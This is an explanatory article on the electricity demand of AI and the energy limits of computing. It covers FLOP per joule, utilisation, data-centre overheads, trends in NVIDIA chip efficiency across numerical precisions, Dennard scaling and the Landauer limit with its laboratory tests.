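# Energy limits on computing and the electricity demand of AI

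## What does computation per joule measure, and why does it matter for AI?

Computation per joule measures how many operations a computer performs for each joule of energy it uses. Every operation turns a little electricity into heat, and artificial intelligence needs a very large number of operations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, at around 10²⁶ operations. How much AI anyone can build or run therefore depends on how much electrical power they can get and how many operations they get from each joule. The research institute Epoch AI, in *AI energy use*, estimates that computation per joule has been rising by roughly 40% a year for AI hardware, while demand for computation has grown faster still.

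Researchers disagree about whether energy will limit AI within a few years, only much later, or hardly at all. Readers need a few units and one equation to follow that disagreement.

### Energy and power

The joule is the scientific unit of energy; lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy, and is equal to one joule per second. Power companies bill in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. For larger quantities, kilo means a thousand, mega a million, giga a billion and tera a trillion.

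Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, and that an average American household uses around 29,000 Wh a day. Large American generators produced about 4,430 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Our World in Data reports an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, use around 485 TWh a year.

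Power capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), is the most a site can draw at one moment. Electricity consumption is what it uses over a period. A 1 GW data centre that ran at full capacity all year would consume 8.76 TWh (1 GW times 8,760 hours). But in its directory of large AI data centres, Epoch AI puts average draw at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so 5 to 7 TWh is a better guess.

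The gap is wider when "capacity" means the grid connection an operator has requested. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, project that American data centres will consume 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They equate this with 148 GW of grid connections, because they estimate that operators use only about half of what they request. On that assumption, multiplying announced gigawatts by the hours in a year would overstate consumption by a factor of two.

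### Operations and chips

AI computation consists mostly of adding and multiplying numbers. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and its energy efficiency is its FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). Since a watt is a joule per second, dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP/J. Many manufacturers write "FLOPS" for FLOP per second, but *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), avoids this because readers easily mistake it for the plural of FLOP.

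The energy an operation uses depends on its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen-bit formats (FP16 and the related BF16) were long the standard for AI training. Eight-bit (FP8) and four-bit (FP4) formats use less energy per operation but are less exact. These operations run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from NVIDIA, and Google's TPUs.

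Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until the model predicts its data well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a language model takes approximately six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the six down into a multiplication and an addition to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to correct it. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token.

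### From the datasheet to the building

"Efficiency" can refer to any of four ratios, which differ by large factors. Peak chip efficiency is the FLOP/J an accelerator would reach if it never stalled. Sustained chip efficiency is the FLOP/J it achieves on real work. Facility efficiency counts all the power the building draws, not just the accelerators' share. Task efficiency is the useful output per joule, so better algorithms also improve it.

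NVIDIA's H100 is a convenient example because Epoch AI compares other chips against it. NVIDIA's *H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 and a maximum power of 700 watts. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster explains that such speeds assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and that they halve without it. Most training doesn't benefit from the shortcut, so the more relevant speed is the "dense" peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing that by 700 watts gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

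At FP8 the same chip reaches twice that, 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J, so an efficiency figure without a stated precision means little. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates uses 8-bit dense speeds, on the understanding that most frontier training now runs at that precision. Comparing speeds at different precisions can give meaningless results. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, and notes that "utilisation" calculated this way can exceed 100%.

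Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations per second that a workload achieves. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as tokens processed per second, times the FLOP that each token requires, divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s at the precision in use. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory, results from other chips, and software to schedule the next step. Adding chips tends to increase the waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for above 40% in training, and EPRI finds that most large runs achieve 30–40%.

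A waiting chip still draws power. Enskat and Wiesner measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. When they fed the chips a single text at a time, utilisation fell to around 1%, against 28–44% with 128 texts at once, while power stayed at about 60% of its level with the full batch. Each useful operation then cost more than ten times as much energy. (Energy analysts sometimes use "utilisation" for something else. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training servers, but they count a server in active training as almost fully utilised, however much of its arithmetic capacity goes to waste.)

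Data centers also need power for equipment other than GPUs. In *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* (2025), Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated how much for a site full of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, a later generation than the H100. For each watt that the GPUs draw at peak, the servers containing them draw 1.53 watts in total, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it by another 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs draw, so the GPUs use 41% of its power. Other parts of the servers use about 22%, equipment between servers 9%, and cooling and the other building overheads 29%. Emberson and Cottier took most of these values from reference designs, and real sites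 vary; the efficiency of cooling equipment alone can differ by a factor of two.

The 1.4 is a version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. An industry group, The Green Grid, introduced the measure in 2007. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average among surveyed sites has fallen from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.52. Large new sites often have a PUE of 1.3 or less, and Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for facilities that serve AI. Epoch AI's 1.4 is higher mainly because it describes peak capacity, when cooling needs the most power, and because it leaves out the best-run sites. For the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI assumes 1.2. The peak value determines how many chips a given grid connection can power, while the electricity bill depends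 on the yearly average.

A good PUE can make a data centre seem more efficient than it is. Even at the lowest possible PUE of 1, the GPUs in the GB200 example would get only 57% of the power, because PUE counts everything inside the servers as useful computing equipment. PUE also doesn't measure whether the chips are busy. *From Chips to Grids*, interface's study of AI and energy policy in Europe, criticises current monitoring rules for this gap.

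Estimates of facility power per H100 run from about 1.4 to 2 kW. The low estimate uses the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the system and by a PUE of about 1.14. The high estimate multiplies EPRI's 1,275 watts per GPU at server level by the factors of 1.14 and 1.4 from the GB200 breakdown. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis falls between them at 1.5 kW per chip, based on 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. The table uses 1.7 kW, which is 700 watts times 2.44.

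| Efficiency of an H100 at dense FP16 | Power counted | FLOP/J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak, chip alone | 0.7 kW | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Sustained at 40% utilisation, chip alone | 0.7 kW | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Peak, whole facility | 1.7 kW | 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Sustained at 40% utilisation, whole facility | 1.7 kW | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |

Dividing the dense speed on a chip's datasheet by the chip's own power overestimates the computation a data centre delivers per joule by a factor of six. Using the sparse speed, which the datasheet marks with an asterisk, raises that factor to twelve.

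### The equation, and a 1 GW example

All of this fits into one identity:

> total FLOP = facility power × peak FLOP/J at facility level × utilisation × time

Power here means capacity, so multiplying the first two terms gives the combined peak FLOP/s of the site's accelerators. Multiplying that peak by utilisation and time gives the amount of computation done.

A 1 GW site full of H100s, at 1.4 to 2 kW per chip, would hold between 500,000 and 710,000 of them and have a peak facility-level efficiency of 5 to 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. Running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 10⁹ joules per second and 40% utilisation, it would perform between 1.7 and 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 2 × 10²⁷. That is about five times EPRI's figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The site would use at most 2.4 TWh over the 100 days, about 0.05% of annual US electricity generation.

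Total FLOP is proportional to each term. Running 2 GW instead of 1 GW for the same 100 days would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So would using chips with twice the FLOP/J, or switching from FP16 to FP8 if the model tolerates it and utilisation holds up. Doubling both power and efficiency would give 8 × 10²⁷. Doubling the power raises electricity use to as much as 4.8 TWh, whereas more efficient chips do the extra work with the original 2.4 TWh. A developer that needs only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP could use the better chips to halve the size of the site.

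Utilisation is the term most likely to mislead. The AI developer Reflection published unusually full records of a training run in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained Beam, a language model, on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days, mostly at 16-bit precision. Utilisation reached 21% in steady running but averaged 18%, because the system had to recover from interruptions 103 times and took most of an hour to return to full speed each time. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to restarts, lost work and 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for something else.

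These records allow a check on the identity. Multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by 18%, by 77% and by 21.9 days gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which agrees to within about a tenth. But 18% of 77% is only 14% of peak, about a third of the conventional 40%, and a 1 GW site that ran like this would manage about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days instead of 2 × 10²⁷. Beam may be a hard case because it activates only a small part of its 501 billion parameters for any one token, a design that needs heavy traffic between chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes another run, in which 256 GB200 GPUs achieved 26%, or 33% counting the operations that the software repeats to save memory. So 40% is achievable, but it is an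 optimistic default for new hardware.

The identity leaves out task efficiency because it counts operations, not what they achieve. EPRI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew attention in early 2025 for training models with about a tenth of the computation used for comparable American ones. With no change in power or chips, a tenfold saving of that kind achieves as much as ten times the power would. Effective compute accounts for such gains by multiplying physical computation by the improvement from better algorithms. It matters most for arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast that would happen. Algorithms could in principle improve much faster than anyone can build power stations, though finding better ones takes computation too. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies already use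 many times as much computation for experiments and abandoned models as for their final training runs.

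## How fast has computing become more energy-efficient, and has progress slowed?

For most of the history of electronic computing, the number of operations per joule doubled roughly every year and a half. This pace slowed for ordinary processors around 2000. AI chips have since nominally matched the old pace, but much of their gain comes from using fewer bits for each number.

### Koomey's law

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues published the standard data in 2011. For computers from the 1940s onwards, they divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that this ratio doubled every 1.6 years (1.57 before rounding). The trend, now often called Koomey's law, amounts to an increase of 55% a year, or a factor of about 80 per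 decade.

Energy efficiency improved more slowly after 2000 than the long-run average suggests. Koomey looked at those years separately and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, which is 31% a year, or a factor of 14 per decade. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly.

All of these figures describe efficiency at full load. Most laptops and office computers spend little of the year at full load, and idling and standby can account for much of their electricity use. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD therefore also tracked "typical use" efficiency, which includes the idle hours. It improved faster than peak-output efficiency between 2008 and 2016 because manufacturers greatly reduced the power that chips draw when idle, but such gains run out as idle power approaches zero.

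Efficiency at peak output is the better measure for AI because operators try to keep expensive accelerators busy, and even a stalled GPU draws much of its full power.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Koomey attributes the break to the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. A transistor is a switch, and flipping it means charging or discharging a tiny capacitor. The energy this takes is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Suppose a new manufacturing process makes every length 1.4 times smaller:

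1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. Engineers lower the voltage by 1.4 as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, each flip now takes 1.4³, or about 2.8, times less energy.
4. The smaller transistor switches 1.4 times faster. At that higher speed, its power falls by 2.8 divided by 1.4, which is a factor of two.
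5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give the same power per square millimetre as before.

Each generation could therefore perform 2.8 times as many operations per second in the same area, with no extra power or cooling.

It was the voltage step that failed. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, and engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. A small leakage current still flows, and at room temperature it grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. Leakage was negligible while thresholds were high. By the early 2000s it made up a substantial part of chips' power, and further voltage cuts would have added more leakage than they saved in switching. Supply voltages levelled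 off at around one volt. (Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000; many engineers put it nearer 2005, when clock speeds stopped rising.)

At a fixed voltage, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only by the factor of 1.4 that comes from lower capacitance. Twice as many transistors then produce 1.4 times as much heat, even if the clock runs no faster. Improving efficiency by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.8 should triple its doubling time, from 1.6 years to nearly five. Koomey found a much shorter doubling time of 2.6 years, so better circuit design and small further voltage cuts must have offset a good part of the loss.

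### AI chips

Accelerators mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so they can omit much of the circuitry of a general-purpose processor. Using Epoch AI's database of over 170 accelerators, Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study at MIT, found a faster trend for NVIDIA's chips alone. The study collected specifications for 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32, while rated power took 15 years to double. For the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 operations per joule grew by 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's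 original rate.

An improvement of 40% a year compounds to a factor of 29 over a decade, and 55% a year to a factor of 82. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why they find faster improvement than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI includes many seldom-used chips, and it tracks ordinary arithmetic units separately from units specialised for matrices. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two types of unit because both compete for space on the same chip.

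Pooling fairly shows what buyers got, but it is a weaker basis for a forecast because the curve includes the jump when NVIDIA introduced matrix units in 2017. The curve also includes a change of precision. GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the "FP16" series uses their 32-bit speeds. Even the FP32 series switches to a less precise format, TF32, from 2020.

### Matrix units, manufacturing and precision

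On an ordinary core, fetching and scheduling an instruction and reading its inputs can take more energy than the multiplication. A matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a Tensor Core, spreads that overhead across many operations. A first-generation unit performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. NVIDIA lists the peak FP16 speed of the A100, its 2020 flagship, as 78 trillion FLOP/s on ordinary cores and 312 trillion, four times as many, on matrix units. Designers can enlarge and refine these units, but they can't repeat the gain from introducing them.

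The table shows the four flagship generations since 2020, using dense speeds and rated power. The speeds for the A100, H100 and Rubin come from NVIDIA datasheets, and those for the B200, a Blackwell chip, come from Lenovo Press. The A100 had no 8-bit floating-point format, so its 8-bit entry is for integers. Rubin has two rows because its power rating is uncertain.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit, 10¹² FLOP/J | 8-bit | 4-bit floating point |
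| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 0.78 | 1.6 | none |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |

Moving from an A100 to Rubin would give 2.2 to 2.8 times as many operations per joule for 16-bit work, or 20 to 25 times as many if the work also moved from 16 bits to 4. The additional factor of almost nine comes from lower precision and from the extra silicon that NVIDIA has given to low-precision arithmetic.

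Datasheets don't show how much manufacturing and design each contributed, but transistor counts give a rough idea. Slides hosted by ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre, list 54 billion transistors for the A100, on a 7-nanometre process. Tübingen ML Cloud lists 80 billion for the H100, on a process called 4N, and Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists 336 billion for Rubin, on a 3-nanometre process. That is 135 million transistors per watt for the A100, 114 million for the H100 and 146 to 187 million for Rubin. Under Dennard scaling, the figure would have doubled with each full shrink. Instead it rose by 10–40% in six years, although clock speeds and the share of transistors switching at once also affect it.

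NVIDIA built the B200 on a refinement of the H100's manufacturing process, so comparing the two chips isolates the effect of design fairly well. Sixteen-bit efficiency still rose by a factor of 1.6. Matrix units and lower-precision arithmetic have therefore done more to make AI chips efficient than smaller transistors, which made room for both.

NVIDIA's headline figure combines all of these gains. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a thousandfold increase in AI speed in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the figure compares 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit sparse speed in 2024. Removing a factor of four for precision and two for sparsity leaves a speedup of about 130 times, and part of that came from larger chips that draw more power.

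### Why the move from 16 to 4 bits can hardly be repeated

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible, which would reach a single bit. Accuracy becomes a problem well before that, because a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Software already compensates at 4 bits by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

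The savings shrink as well. Chips keep running totals at higher precision and must still store and apply the scaling factors, so a 2-bit operation would use more than half as much energy as a 4-bit one. Chipmakers can already build low-bit hardware. ALCF slides show that the A100's matrix units accepted 4-bit and even 1-bit integers in 2020, though NVIDIA lists neither format for Rubin. But low-bit arithmetic is useful only if models still work with it, and 4-bit floating point is close to the lowest precision at which they do. Reflection trained Beam mostly at 16 bits in 2026, on chips that support 4-bit arithmetic.

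NVIDIA's next step is sparsity, which means skipping some operations. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which the company presented sparsity as the successor to its moves to FP8 and FP4. The hardware drops two of every four values when they are close to zero, and NVIDIA says most models need no changes. On Rubin, this raises peak 4-bit speed by 43%, from 35 to 50 quadrillion FLOP/s. Skipping half the values can at most double the speed, so the gains from sparsity are also limited. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPU progress will continue at past rates, because lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU may soon bring diminishing returns.

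### Is Rubin more efficient than Blackwell?

Sharma (2026) argues in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that the operations per joule of Nvidia's Rubin chip are "not strictly higher" than Blackwell's, because rated power rose from about 1 kW to between 1.8 and 2.3 kW. The paper attributes Rubin's advantage to whole racks, where faster memory and faster links between chips reduce the energy needed to move data.

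Sharma is right that Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at 16 bits, where the B200 reaches 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP/J and Rubin reaches 2.2 × 10¹² at best. But Rubin is more efficient at lower precision. Dense 8-bit and 4-bit efficiency both rose by a factor of 2.2 if Rubin draws 1,800 W, and by 1.7 if it draws 2,300 W. Sharma gets a different result because his table lists the B200 at 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J for sparse 4-bit work, more than twice the 1.8 × 10¹³ that NVIDIA's specifications imply. His 8-bit entry is too high by a similar factor. With the correct figure, Rubin is also more efficient on sparse 4-bit work, at 2.2 to 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/J.

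The comparison somewhat overstates Rubin's improvement, because the B300 came out between the two chips. The B300 runs at 1,100 W and has the same dense 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the B200. NVIDIA rates it at 1.5 times the B200's dense 4-bit speed but only about a thirtieth of its 64-bit speed. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI doesn't. Rubin's 4-bit gain over the B300 is a factor of 1.2 to 1.6.

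Rubin's power rating remains unclear. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 W in the footnotes to its preliminary datasheet, while the 2,300 W figure comes from an unofficial report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Comparing complete eight-GPU servers avoids relying on either figure. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* gives about 24 kW for the Rubin server, and NVIDIA gives at most 14.3 kW for the B200 version. Measured as speed divided by server power, the Rubin server's efficiency is 2.3 times that of the B200 server at dense 4-bit and 8-bit precision and 6% higher at 16-bit.

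NVIDIA advertises that its Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the older GB200 rack, but that figure is for one model under chosen conditions, and energy per AI task can fall much faster than energy per operation. On the same page, NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per GPU including cooling. But it rates a 72-GPU rack at 227 kW on its highest power setting, or 3.2 kW per GPU before cooling. The site could not run every GPU on that setting at once, so dividing its advertised peak speed by 100 MW would overstate its efficiency.

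### Where "slowdown" is the right word

| Measure of efficiency | Period | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers at peak output (Koomey) | 1940s to 2000s | 1.6 |
| Computers at peak output (Koomey) | after 2000 | 2.6 |
| Leading AI accelerators (Rahman) | up to 2024 | 2 |
| Fastest NVIDIA GPU each year, FP16 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA flagships, 16-bit on the A100 to 4-bit on Rubin | 2020–2026 | 1.3–1.4 |
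| NVIDIA flagships, 8-bit throughout | 2020–2026 | 2.3–2.6 |
| NVIDIA flagships, 16-bit throughout | 2020–2024 | 2.6 |
| NVIDIA flagships, 16-bit throughout | 2020–2026 | 4.0–5.2 |

For ordinary processors, gains in peak-output efficiency clearly slowed around 2000, but gains in typical-use efficiency had not slowed by 2016, when Koomey and Naffziger's data end. For AI chips, whether progress has slowed depends on numerical precision. Buyers who adopted each new number format saw no slowdown. At a constant 8 bits, progress has been steady but close to the slower, post-2000 rate of Koomey's law. At 16 bits, efficiency grew 35% a year between the A100 and H100 and 26% a year between the H100 and B200, then stayed flat or fell with Rubin. The Rubin result reflects NVIDIA's decision to devote silicon to other formats, so it doesn't show that 16-bit arithmetic has reached a physical limit.

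Memory has consistently improved in energy efficiency more slowly than processing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt doubled only every 3.9 years in the fastest GPUs. The efficiency of workloads limited by memory bandwidth has therefore improved much less than peak operations per joule.

A forecast that extends the 40% or 55% trend assumes that designers will keep finding one-off gains as large as those from matrix units and 4-bit arithmetic. Without such gains, historical 8-bit data suggest that efficiency would grow by about 30–36% a year, for as long as present chip technology can still improve.

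## What is the least energy that physics allows a computation to use?

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and ordinary computers erase information in almost every operation. At room temperature this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. For 8-bit arithmetic, the limit allows at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, depending on how many bits each operation erases. The best chips of 2026 reach about 10¹³ FLOP/J.

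### One particle in a box

Picture a box that holds a single gas particle and has a thin partition across the middle. If the particle is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. The surroundings keep the box at temperature T. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before:

1. Remove the partition, which takes no energy. The particle now wanders through the whole box.
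2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The particle keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston. The particle is now on the left.

A single particle in a volume V at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume while V halves gives the work done on the particle, kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. The particle's energy depends only on its temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

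The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit, whatever the mechanism. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of equally likely states. Erasure halves that number, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

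At 300 kelvin (27°C), kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit is lower at lower temperatures, but refrigerating a computer saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves.

### Which operations erase information?

Rolf Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, considered a particle that can rest in either of two wells with a barrier between them. Someone who knows which well the particle is in can move it to the other with no net use of energy, by pushing it up the barrier and recovering the energy on the way down. But a circuit applies the same procedure whichever well the particle is in. Without friction, no single procedure can bring the particle to rest in the same well from both starting points. If it could, the reversed motion would lead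 from one starting state to two different ends, which is impossible under the laws of mechanics. So a procedure that brings the particle to the same well from either start has to turn some energy into heat.

Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs give 0. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues calculate in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that an AND gate with equally likely inputs loses 1.19 bits per use if it doesn't keep those inputs, and that most common gates lose about one bit. The loss depends on the data, and they describe a memory cell that loses less than a thousandth of a bit per operation because it nearly always receives the value it already holds.

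Landauer doubted that a useful computer could avoid erasure. A computer could save every intermediate result, but its memory would fill up and eventually have to be cleared. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear it without erasing anything. The machine keeps a record as it computes, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backwards, which undoes the record step by step. Any general-purpose computer can work this way in principle.

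It follows that computation itself has no minimum energy per step. The mathematician John von Neumann said in 1949 that every elementary decision must use at least kT ln 2 of energy. Bennett (1982) suggests in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that people believed this because they confused moving entropy from one place to another with creating it. The limit therefore applies to today's computers, which constantly discard intermediate results, but not to reversible ones.

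### Laboratory tests

Because 10⁻²¹ joules of heat is hard to detect directly, physicists have used microscopic beads in water, where they can calculate the heat from a bead's recorded path and the forces on it.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in full the first direct test of the limit, which a group in Lyon made in 2012. A laser flickering between two spots about a micrometre apart created two wells for a silica bead two micrometres wide. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the "0" well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as the push became slower, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT,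 close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push it the right way.

The low barrier was a weakness because the bead sometimes hopped back, and the group averaged only over runs that ended in the intended well. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem with a barrier of 13 kT. They used virtual wells, in which a camera tracked a 200-nanometre particle and a computer applied the electric force that real wells would exert, updating it every 10 milliseconds. Slow erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle to one side. The particle ended up in either well at random,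 so nothing was erased, and the work was only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the strongest evidence here because it shows that the energy was needed to erase the bit, not to move the barrier.

Other experiments agree. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test with a single atom, and another in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information dissipated much less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that erasing a bit with two unequal wells can take less than kT ln 2. This is consistent with Landauer's principle, because resetting a particle to the roomier well doesn't halve the space available to it, and moving it back to the narrower one takes correspondingly more energy.

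### Why real bits need more energy

A real bit has to hold its value despite thermal noise. The chance that random motion carries it over an energy barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). In the Lyon experiment, raising the barrier from 2.2 kT to about 8 kT lengthened the typical time between spontaneous hops from 10 to 3,000 seconds.

Chips need much higher barriers. The H100's 80 billion transistors run at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which creates about 5 × 10²⁷ opportunities a year for noise to cause an error. Keeping the expected number of errors below one a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise allows a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability. Because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, accepting more errors saves little energy.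 A chip that tolerated a million times as many would still need a barrier of 50 kT. A circuit could in principle recover the barrier energy after each switch, but present chips turn most of it into heat.

Models of transistor circuits show the same steep trade-off. *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation* (2022) finds that raising a memory cell's supply voltage from about 52 to 129 millivolts lengthens the average time between errors from 100 nanoseconds to 20 milliseconds. In *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (2026), Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues find that this time grows exponentially with the square of the voltage. They also find that raising the voltage achieves the same stability with less heat than linking several unreliable cells into one bit.

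According to Murphy and colleagues, an ideal NOT gate needs at least about 36 millivolts to work. Ordinary chips use 700 to 1,000 millivolts, partly for reliability and partly for speed. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, these chips use roughly 400 to 800 times as much energy per switch as they would at the minimum voltage.

Speed has a thermodynamic cost of its own, because pushing something faster through friction produces more heat. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, derived the least work for erasing a bit stored in the position of a particle, like the beads in the experiments:

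> work ≥ kT × (ln 2 + t₀ / 2t)

Here t is the time allowed, and t₀ is roughly the time the particle takes to diffuse between the two wells. Erasing the bit in a time t₀ takes at least 1.2 kT, and erasing it ten times faster takes at least 5.7 kT. The extra work in the bead experiments was three to six times the optimum. For a bead, t₀ is several seconds, but it shrinks with the square of the distance between the wells, so a much smaller bit can be erased quickly without using more energy. The formula doesn't apply directly to transistors.

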